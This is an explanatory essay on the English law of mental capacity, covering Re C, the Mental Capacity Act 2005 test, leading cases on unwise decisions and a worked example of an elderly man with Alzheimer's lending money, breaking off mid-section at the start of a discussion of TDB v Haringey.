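# Mental capacity tests and the right to make unwise decisions

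## How can the law decide who is able to choose for themselves?

In law, mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it has to be made. Most legal systems let adults take risks with their own health, money and safety, and let other people take over a decision only when the person is unable to make it. A capacity test is the set of questions used to judge whether someone is able to make the decision. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 (the Act) now sets out the test for England and Wales. Parliament took much of the test from court decisions of the 1990s, and lawyers still often cite one of these, *Re C* (1994), for the principle behind it.

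### The case of Mr C

C was 68 and had chronic paranoid schizophrenia. He had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital. He was transferred there in the 1960s from prison, where he was serving seven years for stabbing a woman he had once lived with. He had long since stopped being violent but still had some delusions. One, according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no*, was that he was "a great doctor". In September 1993 staff noticed that his leg was swollen. The surgeon at Broadmoor diagnosed gangrene in the foot, and C went to a local hospital. A consultant surgeon there found the leg badly infected and expected C to die very soon unless it was amputated below the knee. The consultant put his chance of survival with any lesser treatment at 15 per cent at most. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one".

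*The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the Singapore Journal of Legal Studies, describes what followed. The consultant surgeon booked the operation for five days later, hoping that C would change his mind. The Broadmoor authorities apparently thought, briefly, that they could go ahead without his consent if two surgeons agreed that he could not decide for himself. Two days before the operation, a solicitor saw C and confirmed that he was still refusing. The surgeon would not operate on an unwilling patient. C did accept a smaller procedure to remove the dead tissue, which succeeded, and the immediate danger receded. But the hospital would not promise to leave the leg alone in future, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

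Mr Justice Thorpe divided such a decision into three stages, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993): taking in and retaining the information about the treatment, believing it, and weighing it, balancing risks and needs, to arrive at a choice. C's own psychiatrist firmly believed that C could not decide for himself. An outside forensic psychiatrist thought that he could, but also said that C took in and retained what the doctors told him without really believing it and could not evaluate it, which looks like failure at two of the three stages. This psychiatrist could not tell whether C's disbelief came from his illness, from ordinary conviction or from both. Thorpe nonetheless found that C had understood and retained the information, that "in his own way he believes it", and that he had reached a clear choice. Thorpe had also heard C give evidence, which may explain why he differed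 from the psychiatrist, but his reading of the belief stage was still generous. He granted C an injunction forbidding amputation, then or later, without C's express written consent.

The finding mattered because a capable adult's refusal binds the doctors, and a surgeon who ignores it commits a battery, the civil wrong of touching someone without consent. The Court of Protection, which now decides disputes about capacity in England and Wales, restated the rule in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), saying that such a decision "does not have to be justified to anyone".

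When a person lacks capacity, others must decide in that person's best interests. Mr B was 73 and, like C, had paranoid schizophrenia and faced death within days unless surgeons amputated his foot. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes how he heard the voices of angels and of the Virgin Mary. His illness deprived him of capacity, so his refusal, unlike C's, could not settle the matter, and the judge had to decide whether the operation would be in his best interests. The judge concluded that it would not, so Mr B also kept his foot.

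The law presumes that every adult has capacity until the evidence shows otherwise. Lord Donaldson had stated this presumption in *Re T* (1992), a case about a refused blood transfusion, so C had nothing to prove. Before his case, it had protected few people in court. *The Right to Choose* points out that in every other case of this kind from 1989 onwards the judges had found the presumption displaced, although it concedes that most of those patients plainly could not decide and that clear cases of capacity rarely reach a judge.

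### Label, result or process

Thorpe could have used a simpler test. The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991), a consultation paper by the public body that recommends law reform in England and Wales, found three approaches in the literature. Under a status approach, capacity depends on a label, so others would decide for C because he has schizophrenia. Under an outcome approach, it depends on the choice itself, so C would lack capacity because nobody in his right mind would accept an 85 per cent risk of death to keep a foot. Under a functional approach, it depends on how the person decides, whatever the label or the choice.

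Status rules are hard to do without, even though they are easy to dismiss. They require no individual assessment, and they let a bank or a surgeon know in advance whether someone can legally make a decision. Age limits work this way everywhere. Some fifteen-year-olds would make better decisions about their money than some of their parents do, but contract law does not require anyone to find out which. Even reformers who wanted to get away from labels kept age limits. The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1993) proposed a new system of decision-making for adults and set the minimum age at 16. Its discussion of that age was mostly about overlaps and gaps with the legislation on children, and hardly at all about how well sixteen-year-olds reason.

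Deciding capacity by status wrongly excludes many people who are able to choose and wrongly includes others who are not. For example, the jury rules in force in 1991 excluded anyone who regularly saw a doctor for mental illness, however able, while a person with a severe learning disability who lived in the community and had no regular treatment stayed eligible. Older rules were cruder. At one time marriage was enough to put a woman under a legal incapacity, and until the Mental Health Act 1959 certain detained patients automatically lost control of their property, without any enquiry into what they could manage. Age limits at least apply to everyone and are temporary, whereas a psychiatric diagnosis can last for life.

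Diagnosis has a more modest use as a threshold to meet before anyone examines the person's abilities. The Commission set out the arguments in 1993. A threshold keeps officials out of the lives of people who are merely eccentric or disorganised, and the European Court of Human Rights had already required objective medical evidence before a state could detain someone as being of unsound mind. But critics feared that everyone would assume incapacity once a doctor had diagnosed a disorder. The Commission leaned towards keeping the threshold, and the Act still has one. A 2025 appeal, summarised in Mental Health Law Online's *ICLR (2025) WLR(D) 96* (2025), supports the critics' concern. The court found that a judge had conflated the impairment with the inability to decide, and that this circular reasoning risked making incapacity inevitable for anyone with a mental impairment.

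The common-sense case for judging capacity by outcome is that people worry about capacity because of bad outcomes. The Commission's 1993 paper gives the example of a gambler who understands the odds, foresees the loss and bets anyway because he enjoys the risk. Most people would let him. But on this argument, if the likely result is so disastrous that no reasonable person could accept it, he lacks part of what people ordinarily mean by a sound mind, despite his understanding. The test could require a mental disorder, so that it would not catch people who simply like danger. The same reasoning might apply to people dependent on alcohol or drugs, some of whom would readily call their own choices perverse.

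What defeats this argument, to my mind decisively on the Commission's own reasoning, is that people weigh the same facts differently.

 

Patients differ in whether they put survival or an intact body first, and an assessor who calls the second choice irrational is mostly stating his own preference. The Commission doubted that anyone could in practice demand a rational process without also demanding a reasonable result, and it defended a "right to be wrong". Judges have since taken a similar view. In 2014 a court upheld a 62-year-old woman's refusal to have her gangrenous leg amputated, although she had schizophrenia, as BioEdge's *UK woman wins right to refuse life-saving amputation* reports. The judge warned against allowing "the tail of welfare to wag the dog of capacity", meaning that concern for a patient's welfare should not determine whether she is found to have capacity.

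A functional test assesses whether a person can make a particular decision. On the same day, a woman with dementia may be found unable to manage her investments but able to decide which of her children she wants to live with. The idea is much older than the 1990s. Nineteenth-century judges held that people making a will had to understand what they were doing, recall what they owned and consider who had a claim on them. A person with delusions could still make a valid will, as long as the delusions had not influenced who inherited what.

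The test takes effort to apply, and its results are uncertain. Somebody has to sit down with the person, explain the choice and form a judgement. In daily life this is usually a carer or a nurse working by instinct. The Commission admitted that the test was "not easy to define or to apply". Whoever applies it can also distort it, which they could not do with an age limit. The Commission had warned in 1991 that a doctor could insist on a grasp of technical detail that few patients have, or could find fault with a patient's reasoning merely because the doctor did not share the patient's values.

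### How English law came to prefer function

These difficulties had already arisen in American psychiatry. In *Tests of competency to consent to treatment* (1977), Roth, Meisel and Lidz sorted the tests then in use into five: whether the patient expresses a choice at all, whether the outcome of the choice is reasonable, whether the reasons for it are rational, whether the patient is able to understand, and whether the patient actually does understand. In C's case, the result would have depended on which test was used. He would have passed the first, but on the surgeon's first figures he would have failed the test of reasonable outcome. Thorpe was satisfied that he understood, but two psychiatrists might well have disagreed about whether his reasons were rational.

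Roth and his colleagues did not think that a better definition would solve the problem. They compared the search for a single test to the search for the Holy Grail, and argued that judgements of competency reflect social biases as much as law or medicine. They wrote that doctors tend to apply an easy test when a patient accepts a treatment with good prospects or declines one with poor prospects, and a hard test when a patient does the opposite. The choice of test therefore depends on the patient's decision, although the test appears to assess competency independently of it.

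Nobody had told C's own psychiatrist that the smaller operation had lowered his risk of dying. Thorpe discounted her evidence partly because he thought her belief that C would soon die had influenced her view of whether C could decide. If Thorpe was right, a change in the surgical risk would have changed her assessment of C's capacity, even though his mental state was the same.

In England, the pressure for reform came instead from lawyers and a court case. The Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, published a discussion document in 1986, and *Re F* reached the courts in 1989. The case concerned the proposed sterilisation of a woman of 36 whose understanding the courts compared to that of a small child. According to the Law Commission's *Mental Incapacity* project page, it drew public attention to the fact that no person or court could make a medical decision for an adult who was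 unable to make it. The House of Lords allowed doctors to treat such patients out of necessity, in their best interests. This left each doctor to decide whether a patient lacked capacity, with no clear test to apply and no one to check the decision unless somebody objected.

By the time it published its 1993 sequel, the Commission had received more than 120 responses to its 1991 paper. A large majority favoured a functional test, though they complained that the existing tests were neither clear nor widely understood. The Commission also recognised that understanding might not be enough, because a person can fully understand a choice and still be driven to it by a compulsion or by pressure from someone else. It proposed to cover people whose disorder prevented them from making a "true choice".

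The Law Commission's final report, *Mental incapacity* (1995), chose the functional approach over the status and outcome approaches. The legal scholar Sam Boyle quotes its reasons in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*. The status approach was "quite out of tune" with the aim of encouraging people to take every decision they are able to take. The outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". Both reasons are compatible with status being easy to apply and with outcomes mattering. The Commission was choosing whose mistakes to tolerate, and it preferred letting people sometimes harm themselves to letting others overrule them for being unusual.

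The Act became law in April 2005, after ten years of further consultation and debate. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) call its test "functional" because it looks at "the decision-making process itself". The Act also set up a new Court of Protection. The previous body of that name dealt only with property and financial affairs, but the new court can also decide about health and welfare.

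Outcomes still matter at one point, when someone decides whether to test a patient's capacity. Doctors seldom question the capacity of a patient who agrees with them. Boyle points out that a refusal that looks unwise often prompts the assessment, and some guidance for professionals recommends assessing capacity in that situation. This seems hard to avoid, since nobody can examine everyone about everything, and a dangerous choice is a sensible place to look. But it means two patients with the same abilities can end up with different legal standing, because the one who agreed was never tested.

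## How does the Mental Capacity Act test work?

Anyone who doubts whether an adult can make a decision has to work through sections 1 to 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Under the test in section 2(1), a person lacks capacity if, at the time of the decision, they are unable to make it for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The rest of these sections mainly covers how to apply the test, including who has to prove what, what help the person must have first, and what counts as being unable to decide.

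Because the law presumes capacity, whoever claims that someone lacks it must show that this is more likely than not. This is the ordinary standard in civil cases, well below the one for a criminal conviction, and it stays the same even for a decision as serious as an amputation. Section 2(3) also forbids anyone to infer incapacity merely from age or appearance, or from a condition or behaviour that might lead people to unjustified assumptions. The official *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* (2007) mentions tattoos, religious dress, talking to oneself and avoiding eye contact as things that can mislead. It also cautions that good manners, fluent speech and agreement with the assessor do not prove that someone understands.

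The word "merely" means an assessor can still treat behaviour as evidence, such as a history of coming to harm because the person does not grasp a risk. But difficult behaviour is not enough to show that someone lacks capacity. New Law Journal's *Presumption of capacity reaffirmed* (2025) reports that in *Macpherson v Sunderland City Council*, Mrs Justice Theis found that a woman had capacity to conduct her own court case despite her challenging behaviour and an expert's evidence based on papers.

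### Defining the decision

Because capacity relates to one decision at a time, the assessor has to define the decision first. A person may be able to make one decision about money but not another. In one of the Code's examples, a man with severe head injuries can manage day-to-day spending but not the compensation meant to pay for his lifelong care, because he does not understand what the compensation is for. The court appoints a deputy, who has authority to manage the compensation for him.

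Describing the decision differently can reverse the result. *A Local Authority v JB* (2021) concerned a 38-year-old man with autism and, probably, brain damage from severe epilepsy. JB wanted a sexual partner above all else. He understood the mechanics of sex, pregnancy, infection and contraception, and he knew he could refuse. But he told a psychologist that a woman who had agreed to sex could not change her mind halfway through. The Court of Protection judge asked whether JB could consent to sex, and found he could. The Court of Appeal asked whether he could decide to engage in sex, which includes initiating it as well as agreeing to it, and found reason to believe he could not. In a unanimous judgment given by Lord Stephens, the Supreme Court preferred the Court of Appeal's wording because JB was the one making the approaches.

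Once the assessor has named the decision, they list the relevant information, which covers what the choice is, why it has come up, and the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option and of not deciding. In JB's case, the list included the fact that the other person must be able to consent, and must consent before and throughout sexual activity. His barrister objected that the Act exists to protect the person whose capacity is in question, and that protecting everyone else is a matter for the criminal law. Lord Stephens disagreed, saying that foreseeable consequences include those for other people. Here they included sexual assault or rape for a woman as well as prison for JB.

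Nobody may consent to sex on another adult's behalf, so a finding that JB lacked capacity would rule out sexual relations for him altogether. Respond, a charity for people with learning disabilities and autism, warned of "an elevated abstract test". Lord Stephens answered that the idea is simple and that everyone who has sex must think about whether the other person is consenting. That is a good answer about what a person needs to understand, but courts will only ever test this understanding in people with a suspected impairment. Men without one who share JB's view of consent keep their freedom until they commit an offence. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the judge to reconsider using the correct list of relevant information, without finally declaring that JB lacked capacity.

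The judgment also limits what an assessor can put on the list. A person need not foresee more consequences than people with full capacity normally do, or analyse them more finely. The list depends on how specific the decision is. JB was interested in any woman, so his list was general. When someone in a long marriage develops dementia, the decision can be about their spouse alone, and infection may not be a foreseeable consequence.

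*Updated guidance note on relevant information for different categories of decision*, from the specialist legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, advises everyone involved to agree on the list of relevant information before the assessment starts and to fit it to the person's situation. An assessor who draws up the list afterwards can always find something the person failed to mention.

### Helping the person to decide

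Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help them make it have failed. Lord Stephens described this as a condition that anyone disputing the person's capacity has to meet, and their challenge fails if they cannot show that they took those steps.

The help is often ordinary. The Code describes Luke, who has a brain injury and needs surgery on his leg. When the surgeon explains the operation during the early morning ward round and asks him to sign a form, Luke gets angry and refuses to talk about it. His nurse knows that he is more alert later in the day and better with one person than with a group. After lunch she takes him to a private room and repeats what the surgeon said, and he understands. An assessor who had seen only the ward round might have found that Luke lacked capacity.

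Other people need much more help. JB's local authority arranged for a psychologist to work with him on his attitudes to women and his understanding of consent. He took part in every session and became more motivated, although another psychologist thought his difficulty in reading people was lifelong.

The explanation has to suit the person, with simple language, pictures or sign language if necessary. The assessor then has to check whether the person understood it. The Code recommends doing this after a few minutes, when the person should be able to give a rough account of what he heard. It advises against questions such as "did you understand what I just said?", because the assessor learns almost nothing from a yes.

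### The four abilities

Under section 3(1), a person must be able to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, and communicate a decision. A person who lacks any one of these abilities is unable to decide.

Understanding means having a general grasp of the choice and its likely effects. A patient does not need to know how an anaesthetic works to agree to an operation.

According to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes*, the person only has to retain the information for long enough to make the decision. Notes, photographs and recordings can help the person remember it. In the Code's example, Walter has dementia and cannot always remember his great-grandchildren's names, but he recognises them and wants to buy each of them premium bonds, a government savings product. His solicitor is satisfied that he can make that decision.

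Using or weighing the information means taking it into account when making the choice. Someone with anorexia may be able to explain exactly what will happen if she does not eat, yet have a compulsion too strong for that knowledge to affect her decision. Some people with serious brain damage act on impulse regardless of what they know. This is the hardest of the four abilities to judge because an assessor can easily mistake different priorities for a failure to weigh the information.

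Communication rarely decides a case. It matters for people in a coma and for some with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but cannot move or speak. Blinking for yes or no counts as communicating. A patient who cannot communicate at all lacks the ability to decide under the Act, even though, as the *Explanatory Notes* acknowledge, he can probably understand, retain and use the information. He may have made a decision, but nobody can find out what it is.

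### The causal link

Someone who cannot make a decision lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment is the reason. The leading case on this is *PC v City of York*. 39 Essex Chambers, a set of barristers, quotes it at length in its summary, *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013). PC had a learning disability. In 2006 she married NC, who was serving 13 years in prison for serious sexual offences against his previous wives. She believed he was innocent. Before his release, the local authority went to court because it thought he would be a serious danger to her if they lived together.

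The trial judge found that PC could make nearly every decision in her life, including whether to marry, but could not decide whether to live with her husband. The judge thought she could not understand or weigh the risk of doing so. He held that this inability "significantly relates to" her disability, although he accepted that it was partly due to her impatience to be with her husband.

The Court of Appeal overturned the finding. Lord Justice McFarlane said that the Act requires the inability to be "because of" the impairment, which is a stricter requirement. He thought this mistake was more likely when a judge establishes the impairment first, because the judge can then assume that it explains the inability. He therefore began with whether PC was able to decide, and found the evidence insufficient there too, because nobody had shown why she had capacity to marry this man after his conviction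 but lacked capacity to live with him. Lord Justice Lewison accepted that the professionals thought her decision extremely unwise, but said that the court must leave her free to make it and "hope that everything turns out well in the end".

In JB's case, Lord Stephens adopted McFarlane's order, although logically the order should make no difference because both conditions have to hold. The court first asks whether the person is able to make the decision. Only if he is not does it ask whether there is a "clear causative nexus" between that inability and an impairment. The 2007 Code puts the impairment first, so people who learn the test from it learn the questions in the reverse order. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Unofficial update to MCA Codes updated* notes that the Code has not changed since publication, that a 2022 draft was never adopted, and that professionals should depart from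 the Code where later cases have superseded it.

Judges still get the link wrong. In the case of a man known as ZX, the Court of Protection looked only for a "connection" between his mental condition and his inability to weigh information. The Court of Appeal allowed his appeal because a connection is not enough, according to Mondaq's *Lack of capacity to engage in sexual relations should be based on a clear causative nexus*.

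The causal link is hardest to judge when another person is influencing the decision. In *Nottinghamshire County Council v JW & Anor* (2026), Judge Rogers considered a woman of 57 who had been married for 30 years. An expert had found her intellectual functioning to be at the 8th percentile, and thought she could make decisions unless they involved her husband. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity as a social construct, and the problem of untangling the spider's web* quotes the judge's reasoning. He found that she could make all the decisions, which settled the case. He added that the causal link would have failed anyway, because the only difference between the decisions she could supposedly make and those she could not was her husband's involvement. Any inability was therefore "because of" him. The judge also doubted that her condition counted as an impairment, and observed that 8 per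 cent of the population was a large number of people to bring within the court's reach.

His reasoning on causation is persuasive on those facts, but it does not settle the general problem. A mild impairment may be what makes someone easy to control, in which case both the impairment and the controlling person are causes. The website's commentary describes the law on such cases as "still very unsettled".

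### Capacity that comes and goes

The impairment can be temporary. Delirium, concussion, severe pain and drunkenness can take away capacity for a while, and someone with bipolar disorder may be unable to manage money during a manic phase but able to at other times. If the decision can wait until the person recovers, it usually should.

This works well for an operation, which has a date, but badly for decisions people make repeatedly, such as whom to see or how to spend the evening, because nobody can reassess a person every hour. Courts ordinarily make a general, forward-looking assessment at the date of the hearing and qualify it if there is evidence of fluctuation. In the Court of Protection's *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (2025), the judge was considering one woman's capacity for the second time and called it a challenge that had lasted several years. The woman,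 known as Stitch, was 31 and had a mild intellectual disability, ADHD and difficulties with attachment. As Basra explains in *Case Law Update*, the court found that she lacked capacity to decide where to live, what care to have, whom to see, whether to have sexual relations and how to use the internet.

### Who makes the assessment

The assessor is usually whoever needs the person's consent to do something. A care worker judges whether a resident can agree to a bath, and a nurse judges whether the same resident can agree to a change of dressing. A doctor who proposes a treatment assesses the patient's capacity to consent to it, and a solicitor assesses a client's capacity to give instructions.

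For complicated or serious decisions, the assessor may need the opinion of a psychologist, a psychiatrist or a speech therapist. Under the Code, the expert only advises, and the person who intends to act must reach the conclusion about capacity. Experts also only advise in court. In JW's case, Judge Rogers rejected much of the expert's opinion and saw it as his role to decide whether her condition qualified under the Act.

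Section 5 protects people who make mistakes in good faith while providing care or treatment. They must take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity, and must reasonably believe that he does and that their actions are in his best interests. Their legal position is then the same as if he had had capacity and consented. A nurse who dresses the wound of a protesting patient does not commit a battery if she reasonably but mistakenly believes that he lacks capacity. She is still liable if she dresses the wound negligently.

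What counts as reasonable depends on who is acting and how urgent the matter is. A family carer does not have to follow a formal process, but must be able to say what steps she took and give objective reasons. Professionals have to do more. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity for Care Providers 1* (2024) quotes the judge in a 2023 case, *North Bristol NHS Trust v R*, who said that a written record must at least give a careful, concise account of the decision, the relevant information, how the assessor conveyed it and "with what result".

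### A worked example: lending £20,000 to a new friend

Mr Dunn is a fictional retired bus driver of 76 who learned a year ago that he has early Alzheimer's disease. He and his wife Jean live on his pension and have £60,000 in savings, all in his name. Four months ago he met Colin at a bowls club. Colin wants to borrow £20,000 interest-free to buy a van for a removals business, and has promised to repay £500 a month. Mr Dunn asks his solicitor to draw up an agreement. His daughter rings the solicitor and tells her that he has dementia and that she must refuse.

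The diagnosis and the daughter's alarm are good reasons to assess him, but they do not answer the question. The solicitor starts by defining the decision, which is whether to lend this sum to this man on these terms. Whether Mr Dunn can manage all his finances is a separate matter. Then she lists the relevant information:

- The money is a loan of £20,000, which Colin is supposed to pay back at £500 a month.
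- It is a third of the couple's savings, and they may need it for repairs or for Mr Dunn's care.
- Mr Dunn has known Colin for only four months, and the business is new.
- Colin may not repay, and going to court might not recover the money.
- Jean relies on the savings too.
- Mr Dunn could refuse, lend less or wait, and Colin might be disappointed.

The list includes Jean because consequences for other people count, but it omits the failure rate of removals firms because few people would look that up before lending money to a friend.

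The solicitor first visits late in the afternoon, with the daughter in the room. Mr Dunn is tired and says he is buying a share of Colin's firm. The solicitor has not yet done much to help him, so she comes back at ten one morning, sees him alone, and goes through the list with him on a single sheet in large print. After a few minutes she asks him to explain it to her. The table gives answers that would suggest he has capacity and answers that would suggest he lacks it.

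| Ability | An answer that would pass | An answer that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | "I'm lending him twenty thousand for a van. He might not pay it back." | After several explanations he still says that he is buying part of the business, or that the bank will refund any loss. |
| Retain | He forgets the monthly figure, finds it on the sheet and carries on. | He loses track of what the money is for before he can choose, even with the sheet in front of him. |
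| Use or weigh | "If he lets me down we've still got forty thousand and the pension. Jean won't like it, but I want to help him." | He can recite the risk, but his illness keeps him fixed on the van, and the risk plays no part in his choice. |
| Communicate | He says yes. If he could not speak, he could nod or point to a card. | He cannot express a choice by any means. |

On the second visit Mr Dunn gives all the answers in the middle column. The solicitor should conclude that he has capacity to make this loan. She does not need to ask whether his Alzheimer's disease causes an inability, because she has not found one. She can advise him to lend less, or to have a claim on the van if Colin stops paying, and he can ignore the advice, since an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. She should record the decision, the list, how she explained it and what he said.

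Suppose instead that on every visit, in the mornings and with every kind of help, he insisted that the bank would refund him. He would be unable to understand the main risk, and the solicitor would have to ask why. If he was always careful with money until his memory began to fail, and he makes similar mistakes about other payments, then his disease is the more likely cause and he lacks capacity for this loan, though he may still be able to handle the weekly shopping money. But if Colin told him that the bank would refund him and has discouraged him from talking to anyone else, and he reasons soundly about money whenever Colin is not involved, then Colin's influence may be the cause. In that case the solicitor could not properly find that he lacks capacity under the Act, although she would have good reason to worry about him.

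A loan is a contract, so she also has to consider the test of capacity to make contracts that judges had developed before 2005. According to the Code, that test still applies and is consistent with the Act's definition, which judges may adopt if they think it appropriate. Section 5 would not protect her if she made a mistake, because drafting a loan agreement is neither care nor treatment.

If Mr Dunn lacks capacity, someone with legal authority over his money would have to decide in his best interests. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2025), a deputy needs the Court of Protection's authorisation to make a loan from the person's funds. If Mr Dunn has already lent the money, the agreement is not automatically void. According to the *Explanatory Notes*, a contract made by someone without capacity is generally voidable only if the other party knew of the incapacity or must be taken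 to have known. To set the loan aside, Mr Dunn's family would need evidence about both his capacity and what Colin knew.

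## What does the right to make an unwise decision protect?

When Mr Dunn ignores his solicitor's advice and lends Colin the money, section 1(4) of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects him. Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision".

The word "merely" means that an unwise choice can never prove on its own that someone lacks capacity, however bad the likely result. It can still be a reason to investigate their capacity, especially alongside other signs. According to the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, there may be cause for concern when a person's unwise choices keep exposing them to serious harm or to people who would exploit them, or when a single choice is plainly irrational or out of character. Anyone who is concerned should then look at the person's past choices and ask whether a new disorder is affecting them, whether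 somebody is pressuring them, or whether they just need more information. Of these, only a disorder could lead to a finding of incapacity.

The Code illustrates this with two examples. Mr Garvey, who sees a psychiatric nurse, wants to go travelling. The nurse worries that he will miss treatment and that his mental health will suffer. After they discuss it, he clearly understands the worry but still thinks a break will do him good. He has capacity to make that choice. Cyril, who is in the early stages of dementia, pays a door-to-door fish seller almost £300. He likes fish, but he used to buy a little at a time and was careful with his money. His daughter makes enquiries and finds that he has been overpaying his cleaner and cannot account for some payments from his savings. She uses a power of attorney he made earlier to take charge of his chequebook.

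The fish purchase is worrying because it contrasts with Cyril's own habits, rather than with what a sensible man would spend. A lifelong spendthrift could have bought the same fish without alarming anyone. The example is weaker on what should happen next. Nobody asks Cyril about his money, so his daughter goes from suspicion to control without the assessment that ought to come in between.

### Ms B's ventilator

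The best-known English case about an unwise refusal is older than the Act. Ms B was 43 and had been a social worker and a head of department. In February 2001 a bleed in her spinal cord left her paralysed from the neck down and unable to breathe without a ventilator. She asked her doctors to switch it off.

According to the judgment in *Ms B v An NHS Hospital Trust* (Butler-Sloss, 2002), two of the hospital's psychiatrists found in April that Ms B had capacity, and staff gave her three days to say goodbye to her family and friends. Then one psychiatrist changed her report, the other changed his to match, and the hospital called off the preparations. In August an independent psychiatrist found that Ms B had capacity. The hospital accepted this but kept ventilating her.

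Her doctors liked her and could not bring themselves to do what she asked. One said she felt she was being asked to kill her patient. They offered a compromise called one-way weaning, in which they would reduce the machine's support over about three weeks and not restore it if she struggled. Her chance of breathing unaided was below 1 per cent, so she would almost certainly still have died, but more slowly and perhaps in pain. Butler-Sloss concluded that the programme seemed designed to help the staff rather than the patient.

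A spinal surgeon, Mr G, gave the most serious evidence against letting Ms B decide. He had known several patients who wanted to die soon after such an injury and were later grateful that nobody had listened. He thought she could not make an informed choice until she had tried rehabilitation and life outside hospital, which might take two years. But his research included nobody who had left hospital on a ventilator, so it was an imperfect guide to her future. Butler-Sloss also pointed out that if a patient had to experience rehabilitation before she could decide about it, she could never refuse to go. People often have to make serious decisions without having experienced the consequences.

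Another expert, the psychiatrist Tom Sensky, said the doctors had wrongly started from Ms B's decision, which they could not accept, instead of from her ability to make it. She valued life on a ventilator less than they did, and more information would not have changed that. Butler-Sloss agreed, and warned of "a benevolent paternalism" that fails to recognise the autonomy of severely disabled people. She held that the hospital trust had treated Ms B unlawfully since August, and said she would award a small sum in damages. In her guidance, she told doctors not to let strong disagreement with a decision cloud their judgement of whether the patient can make it.

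Ms B won partly by explaining herself very well, which is awkward because the law does not require a patient to have good reasons. Butler-Sloss quoted Lord Donaldson's statement in *Re T* that a patient's reasons may be "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". Yet Stauch (2002) objected in *Comment on Re B* that the court examined Ms B's reasons in detail, apparently as a condition of finding her competent. The two positions are compatible if reasons serve only as evidence that someone is able to reason. But a patient who chose to give no reasons would leave a judge with much less to go on, and few patients could give evidence as well as Ms B, whom Butler-Sloss called "a splendid person".

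### A refusal that horrified people

In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and V*, a Court of Protection case, MacDonald (2015) describes C as a woman who had married four times, spent her husbands' money recklessly and, at times, been completely indifferent to her three daughters. She wanted a life that, in her word, "sparkles". Then, within a year, she had breast cancer, went through a bitter separation, and lost her home and business. In September 2015 she took an overdose, which damaged her liver and kidneys.

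C needed dialysis three times a week. One of her doctors put her kidneys' chance of recovery at 85 to 95 per cent, but thought recovery much less likely if it had not happened within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within five to ten days. She refused it. She did not want to grow old, lose her looks or be poor. She was also in pain, exhausted by the treatment and afraid of needing it for life. Her two elder daughters supported her. To treat her by force, doctors would have had to sedate her almost to unconsciousness for every session.

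Two psychiatrists thought that C could not use or weigh her good prognosis because she refused to believe it. A third thought she had capacity, but his report was of limited help because it did not explain why. MacDonald turned instead to the medical notes, which showed that the doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the two psychiatrists assumed. The day before one of her refusals, a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. Her fear of lifelong dialysis was therefore not irrational. The notes and witness evidence also showed that she had accepted the prognosis but rejected the life it offered. She told one psychiatrist, "I know that I could get better," but she did not want it.

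Under MacDonald's distinction, which later assessors have had to work with, a person fails the test if they cannot weigh a piece of information, but not if they can weigh it and decide that it counts for nothing. He thought one psychiatrist had set the standard too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced" position. Many people with no psychiatric diagnosis make major decisions without such a position.

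There is good evidence that C's choice was her own. She had already refused a cancer drug because it "made her fat", and nobody seems to have questioned her capacity then. Her values had not changed, but this time the refusal was likely to kill her within days. But two very experienced psychiatrists disagreed with the result, she had recently tried to kill herself, and MacDonald himself called the case "finely balanced". The burden of proof matters in such a case because the hospital had to show that C probably lacked capacity. It could not, so she was free to refuse. The law accepts that some decisions of this kind will be wrong and irreversible.

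### KK's bungalow and the pull towards protection

KK was 82 and had Parkinson's disease and vascular dementia. Her nursing home treated her well, but she wanted to go back to her bungalow. The experts all agreed that she lacked capacity to decide where to live. Mr Justice Baker heard her give evidence and disagreed, according to Mental Health Law Online's *Re KK; CC v KK [2012] EWHC 2136 (COP), [2012] MHLO 89* (2012). He found her clear, articulate and realistic, as CASCAIDr's *KK v STCC [2012] EWHC 2136* (2017) reports.

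Experts can all be wrong about a person's capacity without any of them being careless. 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* quotes Baker on the "protection imperative", the perceived need to protect a vulnerable adult. People whose job is to keep someone safe may feel drawn to the safer outcome, and so fail to assess capacity with detachment. Baker's warning extended to judges of his own court. The idea came from child protection, where another judge had noticed that doctors could lose their objectivity out of concern for a child.

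The distortion is easy to miss because it can happen while the test is being applied. A social worker who is sure that KK will fall at home hears her play down the risk and records that she cannot weigh it. The social worker sees this as a finding about KK's reasoning, but they may only disagree about how much a fall matters compared with sleeping in her own bedroom. Baker also required only that she be able to handle the salient details.

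Baker also warned against the opposite mistake, giving way to sympathy for an old woman's wish to go home. A judge who does so is no more detached than one who gives way to worry. Meeting KK may have corrected the experts' mistake, but it may also have made this one more likely, and Baker's reasoning does not rule that out. Still, it is hard to see how a court could fairly decide whether she could reason about her home without hearing her do it.

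### When doubt requires an assessment

All these patients were defending themselves against people who wanted to overrule them. TDB, a man in his mid-twenties with autism, ADHD and a personality disorder, instead challenged how his council had assessed his needs. In December 2024 the London Borough of Haringey carried out the assessment under the Care Act 2014, which governs adult social care in England, without first assessing his capacity. He argued that this made the decision unlawful, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *TDB by his Litigation Friend NP (Appellant/Claimant) v London Borough of Haringey* (2026).

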